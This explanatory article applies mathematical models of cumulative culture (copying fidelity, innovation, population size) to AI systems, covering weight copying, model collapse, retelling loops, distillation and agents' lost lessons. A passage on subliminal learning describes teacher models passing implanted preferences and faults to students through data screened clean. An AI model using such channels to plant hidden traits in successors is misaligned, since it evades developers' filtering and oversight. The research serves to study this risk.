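# Which threshold parameters AI systems change: copying fidelity, innovation rate or population size

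## How do models of cumulative culture produce a threshold?

Cumulative culture is knowledge or technology that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples. Michael Tomasello and two colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to name a difference between humans and other animals. Many animals learn from each other, and chimpanzees have the most known traditions after humans. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) cites 39 chimpanzee traditions, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting, that are customary in some groups and absent in others. But it is hard to identify one that a single chimpanzee could not have invented alone, whereas human techniques keep getting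 more elaborate. Researchers still dispute whether a few animal traditions accumulate a little. Cumulative culture is usually compared to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward and cannot slip back.

People who model cumulative culture mathematically count traits, which are units of transmitted knowledge such as techniques, tools or methods of proof. Transmission fidelity is how accurately a trait passes from one learner to the next. Language, imitation and teaching raise it, and *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* adds later cultural improvements, such as breaking a skill into simpler steps. Low fidelity leads to a high loss rate, which is how often traits disappear from the population. The innovation rate is how often new traits appear, whether someone invents them from nothing, modifies an existing trait or combines two. Population size is the number of learners. Many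 of these models have a threshold, a parameter value at which a population goes from losing knowledge as fast as it gains it to accumulating it.

The same quantities apply to AI systems, with some adjustment. A neural network stores what it learned in training in its weights, a very long list of numbers that its owner can copy like any other file. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task. Each instance has a context, the text it can read while working, which includes its instructions and whatever it has found out so far. The context is lost when the task ends unless someone, or the instance itself, saves it. An AI system therefore keeps knowledge in two places with quite different copying properties, which matters when applying models of cumulative culture built for apes and toolmakers.

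### How long a trait survives

In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) asked when social learning alone, without innovation, can keep a single trait going. Suppose a fraction x of the adults can crack nuts with a stone. Each youngster watches one randomly chosen adult and, if that adult has the skill, learns it with probability p. In the next generation, the fraction with the skill is px. Since p is less than 1, the fraction shrinks every generation. Even at p = 0.9, which Enquist and colleagues consider rare in humans and rarer in other animals, less than half of the original share remains after seven generations.

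Now let each youngster watch n different adults. The chance of failing to learn from any one of them is 1 − px, the chance of failing with all of them is (1 − px)ⁿ, and so the next generation's fraction is

x′ = 1 − (1 − px)ⁿ

When the trait is rare, the right-hand side is roughly npx, so the trait spreads if np is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. With two adults to learn from, p has to be above 0.5, and the stable fraction is (2p − 1)/p², which is zero at p = 0.5, about 56% at p = 0.6, and about 99% at p = 0.9. With ten adults, a fidelity of only 0.23 keeps the trait in 90% of the population.

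When each youngster has only one teacher, longer survival and individual discovery do surprisingly little to maintain a trait. Enquist and colleagues first modelled a trait that lengthens its bearers' lives, so that they are available as teachers for longer. At p = 0.9, the trait would have to raise survival time by 111% to stay present in 90% of the population. They also let youngsters who failed to copy the skill work it out for themselves. To maintain the same 90%, 47% of the population would have to be able to discover the skill without a teacher, and copying would then contribute little.

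All of this assumes that p is less than 1, because Enquist and colleagues regard perfect copying as unrealistic. If p is exactly 1, one teacher per learner is enough and the fraction never falls. Computer files are normally copied perfectly, which would be strange among animals.

In a finite population, chance eventually removes every trait, and most new inventions vanish before anyone has copied them. Higher fidelity makes traits last longer on average. Enquist and colleagues simulated populations of 30, 50 and 100 individuals and found that a small increase in p near the threshold turned short-lived traits into "virtually immortal" ones. Trait lifetimes rose more steeply with p in the larger populations. They then gave a verbal argument linking this result to cumulative culture. People have more chances to refine a trait that lasts longer, and a population that holds many traits at once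 has more of them to combine.

### Gains against losses

Lewis and Laland turned that verbal argument into a simulation. They leave individuals out and track only the list of traits that a population holds. There are ten "seed traits", basic inventions that someone could make from nothing, and each run starts with two of them. Then 5,000 events follow, one after another, each of one of four kinds:

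- novel invention (probability r₁) adds a seed trait to the list;
- combination (r₂) joins two existing traits into a new one;
- modification (r₃) adds a variant of an existing trait;
- loss (r₄) removes a trait.

The four probabilities sum to 1, so something happens at every step. A trait stays on the list after it is combined or modified. Each trait also has a utility. Seeds get a random value between 0.75 and 1, a combination gets the value of its better parent plus a little random noise, and a modification gets its parent's value plus similar noise, so some modifications are less useful than the original. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear, which represents people's tendency to copy what works.

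The threshold falls out of simple arithmetic. Assume for the moment that every event other than a loss adds one trait. The list then grows by one with probability 1 − r₄ and shrinks by one with probability r₄, so the expected change per event is

(1 − r₄) − r₄ = 1 − 2r₄

which is zero at r₄ = 0.5. At a loss rate of 0.4 the list gains 0.2 traits per event on average, or around 1,000 over a full run. At 0.2 it gains about 3,000. At 0.6 the expected change is negative, and the population keeps falling back towards an empty list.

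Lewis and Laland's simulations came out close to this. At loss rates above 0.5, there were periods with no socially transmitted culture. At 0.5, limited accumulation was possible, and the number of traits, their complexity and their usefulness all rose sharply as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. At lower rates, accumulation was apparently inevitable, given some combination or modification.

The assumption that every event other than loss adds a trait is slightly wrong, though, because there are only ten seeds, and once a population has them all, novel invention can't add more. Lewis and Laland show two sets of runs with the same loss rate of 0.4. With novel invention at 0.3, combination at 0.1 and modification at 0.2, the number of traits levelled off below a hundred. With novel invention at 0.1, combination at 0.2 and modification at 0.3, it climbed into the hundreds and kept accelerating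 (on a timescale where events come faster the more traits there are). Combination and modification together came to 0.3 in the runs that levelled off, which is less than the loss rate, and 0.5 in the runs that accelerated. A better rule for this model is that loss has to stay below the combined rate of combination and modification, which can go on indefinitely. The threshold loss rate is therefore at most 0.5, and gets that high only when novel invention is negligible.

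To compare the four processes, Lewis and Laland ran 560 simulations, ten for each combination of rates, with the loss rate going from 0.2 to 0.7. They boiled the various measures of each resulting culture (number of traits, complexity, utility and so on) down to one composite score, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum capturing the most variation. The score captured 67% of it. They then regressed the score on each rate separately:

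| Process | Coefficient | Share of variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −6.7 | 0.75 |
| Combination | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Modification | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Novel invention | −0.17 | not significant |

When the loss rate is 0.1 higher, the score is about 0.67 lower. The paper's title comes from this result, which needs a few qualifications.

Because the four rates sum to 1, lowering the loss rate automatically raises creativity, so an effect the regression attributes to fidelity could be due to innovation. To address this, Lewis and Laland ran a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently. The four strongest effects were all either the loss rate or interactions that included it, which supports the original finding about loss. The ranking of the creative processes was less robust, since modification now had a larger effect than combination.

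The 75% also depends on the simulated values, which fall on both sides of the threshold. If every run had used a loss rate between 0.1 and 0.2, loss would have explained much less of the variation and the creative processes more. The conclusion that loss matters most therefore applies to populations near the threshold and doesn't carry over to a population far past it.

The null result for novel invention follows partly from the model's assumptions. Seeds are assumed to be few and simple, and, as Lewis and Laland point out, nobody in their model can create a complex, highly useful trait from scratch. They defend this on historical grounds, arguing that there is little evidence that human inventors work that way. The assumption may well be right about humans, but the simulation doesn't test whether it holds for other kinds of inventor.

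Low loss also has a drawback, because a little loss removes poor variants. When modification was frequent and loss rare, populations accumulated multiple variants of the same traits, many of them poor, and no best version displaced the rest.

### What the loss rate leaves out

Lewis and Laland deliberately left population size out of their simulation, along with everything that happens between individuals. They used the loss rate as a stand-in for copying fidelity because earlier work had found that traits last longer when copying is more accurate. But Enquist and colleagues had also found that traits last longer in larger populations. A loss rate of 0.3 could therefore describe a small population that copies accurately or a large one that copies poorly, and nothing else in the simulation distinguishes the two.

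The 0.5 is therefore a share of events, and a copying accuracy can't be derived from it. Enquist and colleagues also get 0.5, as the critical fidelity with two teachers, but this is a coincidence. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, where brain size and reliance on social learning evolve together, the critical fidelity is about 0.85 if the population already learns socially and close to 100% if it starts out learning mostly alone. That model's assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to social learning, which may exaggerate the effect. None of these figures is an estimate for a real species.

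Lewis and Laland could not have calibrated their model, because they knew of no data on the fidelity of different kinds of social learning or on typical fidelities in different species. Enquist and colleagues had already cited an error rate of 15–25% per generation for birdsong, which they rank among the most faithful transmission known in animals. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018) later produced a better estimate in *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*. They recorded the songs of 615 male swamp sparrows in six populations and fitted simulations of song learning to how common each syllable was. In the best fit, young birds got a syllable wrong only 1.85% of the time and favoured the syllables they heard most often. At that rate, some syllables could last for more than 500 years.

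Swamp sparrows are a problem for any account that explains cumulative culture by copying fidelity alone. They copy songs very accurately, and their traditions rival human ones in stability, but nobody thinks their songs have become steadily more useful over the centuries. In Lewis and Laland's terms, the sparrows have a low loss rate but little worthwhile modification or combination.

Laboratory evidence fits the models better. Chains of volunteers have built paper airplanes, hand-axes or baskets, each person learning from the one before. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that improvement over the chain is more likely with teaching or language and in larger or partially connected groups. Derex adds that the need for fidelity depends on the task. If a tool is simple and its shape shows how to make it, people can improve on it without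 copying the steps faithfully. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that few species copy well because the conditions under which accurate copying evolves may be stricter, or harder to meet, than those for rougher copying.

### Copying the best of N

For a model with the number of learners in it, the standard reference is Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Henrich wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 3,000 years later; soon after that bone tools disappear.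 (Other researchers read parts of this record as sensible adaptation to the climate, and the size of population effects in general is contested.)

Henrich's model has N learners, each with a level of skill at a task such as making fishing spears. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is hard, so most end up less skilled than that person, but a few end up more skilled through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then tries to copy the best of these learners.

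Two numbers describe how the copying goes. The most common result falls short of the best person's skill by an amount α. The results scatter around that point with dispersion β, which measures how widely different learners' outcomes spread. Henrich gives the scatter the shape of a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, mainly because its maximum is easy to calculate. (People often call α the average shortfall. Strictly it is the shortfall at the peak of the curve; the average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner does slightly better than α suggests.)

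The change in average skill per generation takes four steps to work out.

1. Suppose the current generation's skills peak at some value a. Their average is a + 0.577β.
2. The more people there are, the further out the best of them is likely to be. For a Gumbel distribution the expected best of N is a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Everyone copies that person. The new generation's skills peak at α below the best, so their average is the best person's skill − α + 0.577β.
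4. Subtract the old average from the new one. The a's cancel, as do two of the 0.577β terms, leaving

change per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what copying loses. The second is what the population gets back by always picking its best member to copy from. Skill improves if the second is larger, and setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

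If a skill has α/β = 7, the typical copy falls short of the best learner's skill by seven times the dispersion, and N* = exp(6.423), or about 616. With 616 learners, the best is on average seven units of dispersion above the most common skill level. The most common level among the new copies is seven units below the best, so the population ends up where it started. The skill improves with more learners and decays with fewer.

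| α/β | Critical number of learners N* |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

Each one-unit increase in a skill's difficulty ratio multiplies the number of learners needed to sustain it by e, about 2.7. In Henrich's model, a shrinking population can therefore lose some skills while improving others. He illustrates this with a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000. (He estimates 800 to 1,000 for Tasmania at European contact, counting only the people likely to be learning a given craft.) With 4,000 learners, a population can sustain or improve any skill with a ratio below about 8.9; with 1,000, the limit is about 7.5. After the drop, skills between those limits start to decay, while easier ones keep improving, but more slowly. The archaeological record does show Tasmanian stone tools becoming somewhat finer while bone tools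 disappeared.

Because population enters through a logarithm, it must grow a lot to make much difference. Ten times as many learners add 2.3β to the change per generation, whether the increase is from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million. Reducing α by 2.3β has the same effect. For a skill with β = 1 and α = 7, cutting the typical copying shortfall by a third does as much as a tenfold increase in population.

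Dispersion has the largest and least intuitive effect. With α at 7, doubling β from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold to 19 learners, while halving it to 0.5 raises the threshold to about 675,000. If everyone makes the same mistakes, there is hardly anyone better than the rest to copy. In the formula, N is the number of independent draws, and learners who think alike are not independent. The relevant figure is therefore the effective population size, the number of independent learners that would produce as much useful variety as the actual, partly similar ones. Henrich uses the term for the pool of people in contact with each other, and similarity among them can shrink it further.

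Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use this model to study reliance on AI for creative work, which they assume lowers both α and β. In one scenario, people let the AI do most of the work, which halves both parameters. In the other, they use it for advice, which lowers α by 20% and β by 5%. Heavy reliance gave better results at first, but the advice-takers overtook after 18 generations. This is because, in Henrich's formula, halving both α and β leaves the critical population unchanged but halves the speed of improvement above it. Zhong and colleagues chose the percentages to illustrate the mechanism, so the 18 generations are not a forecast.

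Henrich's result is fairly robust to changes in the set-up. If learners copy the best person only some of the time and their own parents otherwise, progress slows in proportion but N* stays the same. Replacing the Gumbel curve with the logistic, another bell-shaped curve, makes no qualitative difference. The model's main weakness is that Henrich had no values of α and β for any real skill and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them, so the 7 above is only illustrative. He also assumes that every learner can tell who is best, which is easier for spears than for medicines.

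Both models also assume a fixed standard for what counts as better. Lewis and Laland give each trait a fixed utility, and Henrich measures skill on a single scale. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, let a society's goals change along with its technology. Open-ended growth was extremely rare in their simulations, and most societies ran out of resources before reaching it.

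### What exact copying does in each model

For AI systems, the most important difference between Lewis and Laland's model and Henrich's is what happens when copying becomes perfect. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means α = 0 and β = 0, so the change per generation is zero for any N. The first round of perfect copying would raise everyone to the level of the best person. After that the population would stay at that level permanently, whatever its size, because copying errors (together with the experiments and lucky guesses that Henrich groups with them) are the only source of anything new.

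Lewis and Laland simulate innovation separately from copying, so perfect copying lowers the loss rate, r₄, without changing the rates of invention, combination and modification. They never simulated loss rates below 0.2, but the arithmetic implies that as r₄ approaches zero, the expected change approaches one new trait per event, as long as the creative processes have material to work with.

Much of this conflict arises because Henrich's model combines copying and improving, which a learner could do one after the other. Suppose that each learner first copies the best version exactly and then tries to improve on it, with results that scatter as they do in Henrich's model. If learners can return to the exact copy when an attempt fails, nobody ends up below the version they copied, and the critical population size disappears. Take the skill with α/β = 7 and only ten learners. In Henrich's original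 model, their average skill falls by about four units of dispersion every generation. With an exact copy to return to, it doesn't fall, and the chance that at least one of the ten beats the current best is about 0.9% per generation, or roughly one improvement every 110 generations. More learners or more varied attempts would speed this up. Avoiding losses does, however, depend on learners recognising failed attempts. If they can't, they will adopt some of the failures and copy those exactly too.

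## How exactly do AI systems copy what they already know?

Copying a finished AI model to another machine preserves its knowledge perfectly, but building a new model does not. The new model usually differs in size or design, so it can't reuse the old one's weights. It has to learn from data, some of which may be text that older models wrote.

### Copying a finished model

A large model with a trillion 16-bit weights fills a two-terabyte file. To check a copy of that file, a computer calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit, for both the original and the copy. If the checksums differ, the computer copies the file again. With a 256-bit checksum, a damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing. Models can therefore be copied repeatedly without getting worse, unlike knowledge passed on by teaching.

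Two copies of a model can answer the same question differently, because models usually select their words partly at random. Owners often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which lowers quality somewhat. A model still disappears if its owner deletes every copy.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, compares digital copying with human teaching. He calls computation "mortal" when it depends on the quirks of one piece of analog hardware, as a brain's does. When that hardware fails, the knowledge is lost, except for what a younger system has slowly learned by mimicking its outputs. Thousands of copies of one digital model can instead each study a different dataset and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.

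In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. A blog post, Jason vs the Noise's *Insight / signal* (2026), gives his figure for a sentence as roughly 100 bits, which is about ten billion times less. At that rate, a teacher who spoke a sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to convey a trillion bits.

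Both figures are reasonable as message sizes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter once you allow for how predictable it is, so a longish sentence of about 100 letters carries about 100 bits. A trillion bits is one per connection, which is low if anything, since each weight usually takes up more than one bit.

But a message can contain far more bits than anyone learns from it. Suppose one copy has read a million sentences. By Hinton's own figure they contain about 100 million bits, and a weight change calculated from them can't hold more information about their subject than they do, even if it takes a trillion bits to write down. The copy could have sent the exact sentences in a much smaller file. Sending the weight change saves the other copies the work of learning from the sentences again, but the ten billion figure still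 overstates the advantage in knowledge, perhaps enormously.

Averaging also dilutes what individual copies learn. If only one copy in a thousand has learned something, a simple average contains a thousandth of the resulting change in its weights. Averaging also requires that the copies have the same design and haven't drifted far apart since they last had the same weights. AI companies can meet these conditions during training, but passing on what an instance learns while in use is harder.

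### How much knowledge can inexact copying sustain?

Much knowledge is useful only as a whole, which the single-trait models in the previous section leave out. This matters when copying isn't exact. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and a longer proof has more steps to get wrong. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed a model of this problem in the 1970s for molecules that copy themselves, and Andersson (2011) applied it to Stone Age technology in *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria*.

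Suppose a technique has L elements, all of them necessary, and a learner copies each one correctly with probability q. The chance of a flawless copy is then q^L. Suppose also that learners are σ times as likely to copy a working version as a broken one. When working versions are rare, each of them produces σ × q^L flawless copies in the time that a broken version produces one copy of any kind. The technique survives only if

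σ × q^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives the maximum length, ln σ / (−ln q).

| Accuracy per element (q) | Maximum length, σ = 2 | Maximum length, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | about 22 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 229 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 2,300 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,930 | about 23,000 |

This maximum length is the error threshold. Above it, errors destroy working versions faster than learners' preference for those versions can restore them. The maximum depends far more on copying accuracy than on preference. Raising accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the maximum tenfold, while achieving the same increase with accuracy still at 0.99 would require raising the preference, σ, from 2 to about 1,000.

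Andersson then simulated techniques that could grow. Longer ones were more useful, so learners favoured them more, and every invention was an improvement. Techniques still stopped growing at about −1/ln q elements, which is roughly 100 for q = 0.99 and 1,000 for q = 0.999. Past that point, an extra element reduces the chance of a flawless copy by more than it adds to the technique's appeal. Raising q raised this limit, and techniques quickly grew to the new one each time, but more frequent invention left it unchanged. With q = 1 there was no limit. Andersson thinks this could explain why stone tools stayed much the same for very long periods, though he has no measurement of q for the people who made them.

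More innovation does help in Lewis and Laland's simulation, where losing one trait leaves the rest intact. Which model fits an AI system depends on what the system knows. Thousands of unrelated facts are like Lewis and Laland's traits, while a large computer program is closer to Andersson's technique.

However, high fidelity doesn't guarantee stability. Andersson (2013), in *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems*, ran a similar model with only 100 learners. Their preference for complex versions drove the whole group past the ceiling, until nobody had a working version left to teach. Larger groups crashed less often but sustained little extra complexity. Letting 5% of failed attempts leave a simpler version that still worked was enough to prevent crashes. An old version saved on disk protects AI systems in the same way.

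### Building the next model

When a company trains a new model, it can reuse the archive of human writing, code and other data from the last one and add whatever is new. The files are exact copies, but each model will miss some of what they contain. These misses don't build up, because every model learns from the original archive. If each model picks up 90% of it, the seventh still gets 90%. If each learned only from the model before, the share would shrink every generation, as nut-cracking did in Enquist and colleagues' model when each learner had only one teacher.

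The archive contains only what someone saved. If a model worked out a method by trial and error during training, the method is in its weights, and the next model has to rediscover it or learn it from the old model's output. Model output also gets into training data by accident. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an internet filling up with AI-written material that is hard to tell from human writing.

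The best-known experiment on training with such text is now rather old. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, which was tiny even then. The researchers trained it further on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage, which produced an artificial dataset the size of the original. Each later model was trained on the previous model's dataset and then wrote its own. Given a test passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. The next one put a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the text was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

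When Shumailov and colleagues threw away the original articles after the first round, later models still learned part of the task but did clearly worse. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance degraded only slightly.

Much of the damage comes from sampling. If one sentence in a million mentions some obscure fact, and a model writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. Then neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Rare material disappears first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data. They proved that in some simple cases, a chain of models with no fresh data must end in late collapse.

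Even when total collapse is inevitable, it can take a very long time. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) gives the expected number of generations before it happens in a simple model. If all outcomes are equally likely at the start, that number is proportional to the size of the dataset times the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. With a million samples per generation, total collapse would take millions of generations. Rare items, such as obscure facts, vanish much sooner.

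Developers don't have to throw away the original data when they add model-written data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if model-written data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that collapse is inevitable with model-written data alone, and that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. However, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% model-written data can halt further improvement. These findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving with more data without getting worse from one generation to the next. The fidelity threshold depends only on whether models get worse across generations, while a halt in improvement affects progress beyond that threshold.

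Developers can also check model-written data before training on it. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes proposals for a separate verifier model that scores each sample and admits only the good ones. This raises σ in the error threshold. The filtering is only as good as the verifier, and training on outputs selected by people or a reward model also shifts the next model towards the selectors' preferences.

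### Chains of retelling

Models copy worst when they restate each other's output with no original to go back to and nobody checking. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) built such a chain in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. One model drew a picture from a text prompt, another described the picture in at most 50 words, and the first drew a new picture from the description. The loop ran for 100 rounds. They did this 700 times, with 100 very different starting prompts and seven settings for how randomly the describing model chose its words.

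The descriptions lost most of their starting content. In one run, a prime minister studying strategy documents became people reading in a library, and then a luxurious red room. Across all 700 runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". They measured drift on a scale where 0 means the same direction of meaning. After 100 rounds, the descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 away from their starting prompts. That is nearly as far as the starting prompts were from each other, which averaged 0.90 because an algorithm had picked them to be as different as possible. Reducing the randomness hardly helped, and other combinations of models also converged.

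The word limit accounts for some of this. Fifty words carry a few hundred bits by Shannon's estimate, which is very little for a detailed picture, so the image model has to fill in the rest. Hintze and colleagues think the limit may amplify the convergence. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that in a similar loop, most pictures already closely resembled the previous one by the second round.

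More important, nothing in the loop favoured faithful descriptions over unfaithful ones. That means σ = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the maximum length in Andersson's formula is zero. Without selection, a chain of imperfect copies eventually loses everything specific to its starting point and keeps only what the copiers tend to produce anyway, which in this case is probably the most common sort of picture in their training data. Human chains behave similarly. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932 and cited by Hintze and colleagues, people reproduced stories from memory one after another, and the stories drifted towards what the participants already expected.

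Such drift doesn't always degrade the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which generations of simple networks, each trained on data from the one before, settle on a dataset that is more structured and easier to generalise from, but still different from the original.

### What distillation passes on

Developers also use the mimicry that Hinton describes for mortal hardware to move knowledge from one AI model to a different one. They call it distillation, a name from a 2015 paper that Hinton co-wrote. A "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the simplest version, these outputs are text. In a richer version, the student also trains on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). That adds tens of thousands of numbers per token,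 so a sentence from a digital teacher can carry far more information than one from a human teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show roughly how much difference this makes in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They implanted a preference for an animal in teacher models, which passed it to student models through these probabilities. A few hundred different passages, each used many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000, even though they had screened the passages for mentions of the animal.

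In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Their explanation was that if both models start with the same weights, a student that adjusts its weights to match the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways.

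Researchers still disagree about how much a shared start matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires it, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, but much less. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A handful of tests could easily miss an effect that small, which may explain the disagreement.

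The copying isn't exact even when it works. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes pick up a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same. Still, a model's descendants can inherit a fault that no reader would find in the training data. A copying channel can hinder the build-up of knowledge by losing useful traits or by keeping bad ones. Distillation between closely related models seems to be good at keeping both useful and bad traits. Developers who want to remove a fault have to test how the student behaves, because filtering the data may not be enough.

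### How far past the threshold?

Weight copying is so much more accurate than the threshold requires that the exact margin hardly matters. If each of the 16 trillion bits in a large model had to be right, then with σ = 2, copying would meet the threshold if it got fewer than one bit in 23 trillion wrong. Checksums bring the rate of undetected errors far below that. The requirement is also too strict, because models still work after their owners round off most of the bits.

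Nobody has measured q for knowledge that passes from one model to a different one. q matters less where the original data survives, because errors don't compound. Human knowledge already in the archive is therefore safe as long as companies keep the archive and new models learn from it about as well as old ones did. Knowledge that exists only in a model's weights or output lacks this protection.

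Whether that knowledge survives depends a lot on whether anyone can test it. Suppose a model has to restate a 100-step procedure for its successor and gets each step right 99% of the time. Only 37% of its versions will be flawless, and the procedure will die out unless learners prefer working versions by more than 2.7 to 1. But if there is a reliable test, such as running a program or checking a formal proof, the model can write ten versions and keep one that passes, with a 99% chance that at least one will. For a 1,000-step procedure, only about one version in 23,000 is flawless, so ten attempts will almost certainly fail. If the model can split the procedure into ten 100-step parts and test each separately, twenty attempts per part give it a 99.9% chance of getting every part right. Once a version passes, the computer can save it as a file and copy it as exactly as it copies weights.

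Tested code and proofs are thus well past the threshold too. Much other knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing, has no quick test. If such knowledge passes between models only through retelling, σ may be close to 1, and even 99.9% accuracy wouldn't preserve much of it for long.

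## Can what one AI instance learns reach the others?

In Enquist and colleagues' model, youngsters can learn from a discoverer for as long as the discoverer lives. But when an AI instance works something out during a task, usually no other instance learns from it. The discovery is in the instance's context, which disappears when the task ends. Many other instances may be running on the same weights, but those weights contain only what the model learned in training.

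For a lesson to reach another instance, something has to save it, and the other instance has to find it at the right moment and apply it correctly. If each of these three steps works half the time, the overall fidelity is 0.5³, or about 12%. A trait that people passed on at that rate would need more than eight teachers per learner to survive. Lessons saved in files can survive lower fidelity because files outlast their authors and any number of instances can read them, but an unsaved lesson is lost immediately.

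### How much is there to lose?

In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's parent company, measured how much AI agents learn while they work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The group gave agents 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal proof and games. Human experts had put an average of 57 hours into each task. The agents had at least 12 hours and could submit work to a separate judging program for feedback.

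Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is working time, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is the steepness of the curve (unrelated to Henrich's β). According to ByteDance, solving one part of a task helps with neighbouring parts, but progress slows as fewer unsolved parts remain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

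An agent's score can rise because it is learning or because more attempts produce more lucky ones. To separate the two, the researchers had Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 of the tasks under two setups. It averaged 43.0 in one long run with all its files and feedback, and 36.1 in six separate two-hour runs, with everything wiped in between and only the best result counted. The 6.9-point gap roughly measures what an organisation loses if each instance starts from scratch.

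Saving files recovers only part of this. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though both versions could write notes to disk. Some of that gap may come from being able to read more at once. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent that had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves submitted 224 versions, of which only 27 noticeably improved its best score. Someone who saved only the final program would have the successes but wouldn't know which other approaches to avoid.

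Agents are also learning faster. On 18 tasks where different models started out about equal, the gain over the first two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. ByteDance fitted a trend that doubles about every three months. The trend rests on few tasks, and some tasks in the wider benchmark are faulty. *Avalon-M1* (2026) later used 49 of the public tasks and left out those that had implementation problems or let agents score without doing the work. If the trend is roughly right, each instance now has much more to pass on than it did a year ago.

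### Notes and skill files

The simplest way to preserve a lesson is to write it down. Agents already do this for themselves through compaction, in which a model replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up context. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation the two of them had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

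More fundamentally, Patel thinks that notes cannot replace practice. In Patel's analogy, a student tries the saxophone once, fails, and leaves notes for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. However good the notes become, nobody will play Charlie Parker at the first attempt. According to Patel, leaving notes was the only way users could teach a language model in 2025. A human editor improves by noticing many small things over months, but the model lost what it had learned about a user's taste at the end of each session. It lacked continual learning, the ability of a deployed system to make lasting improvements from its own experience, and Patel saw no obvious way to add this to existing models.

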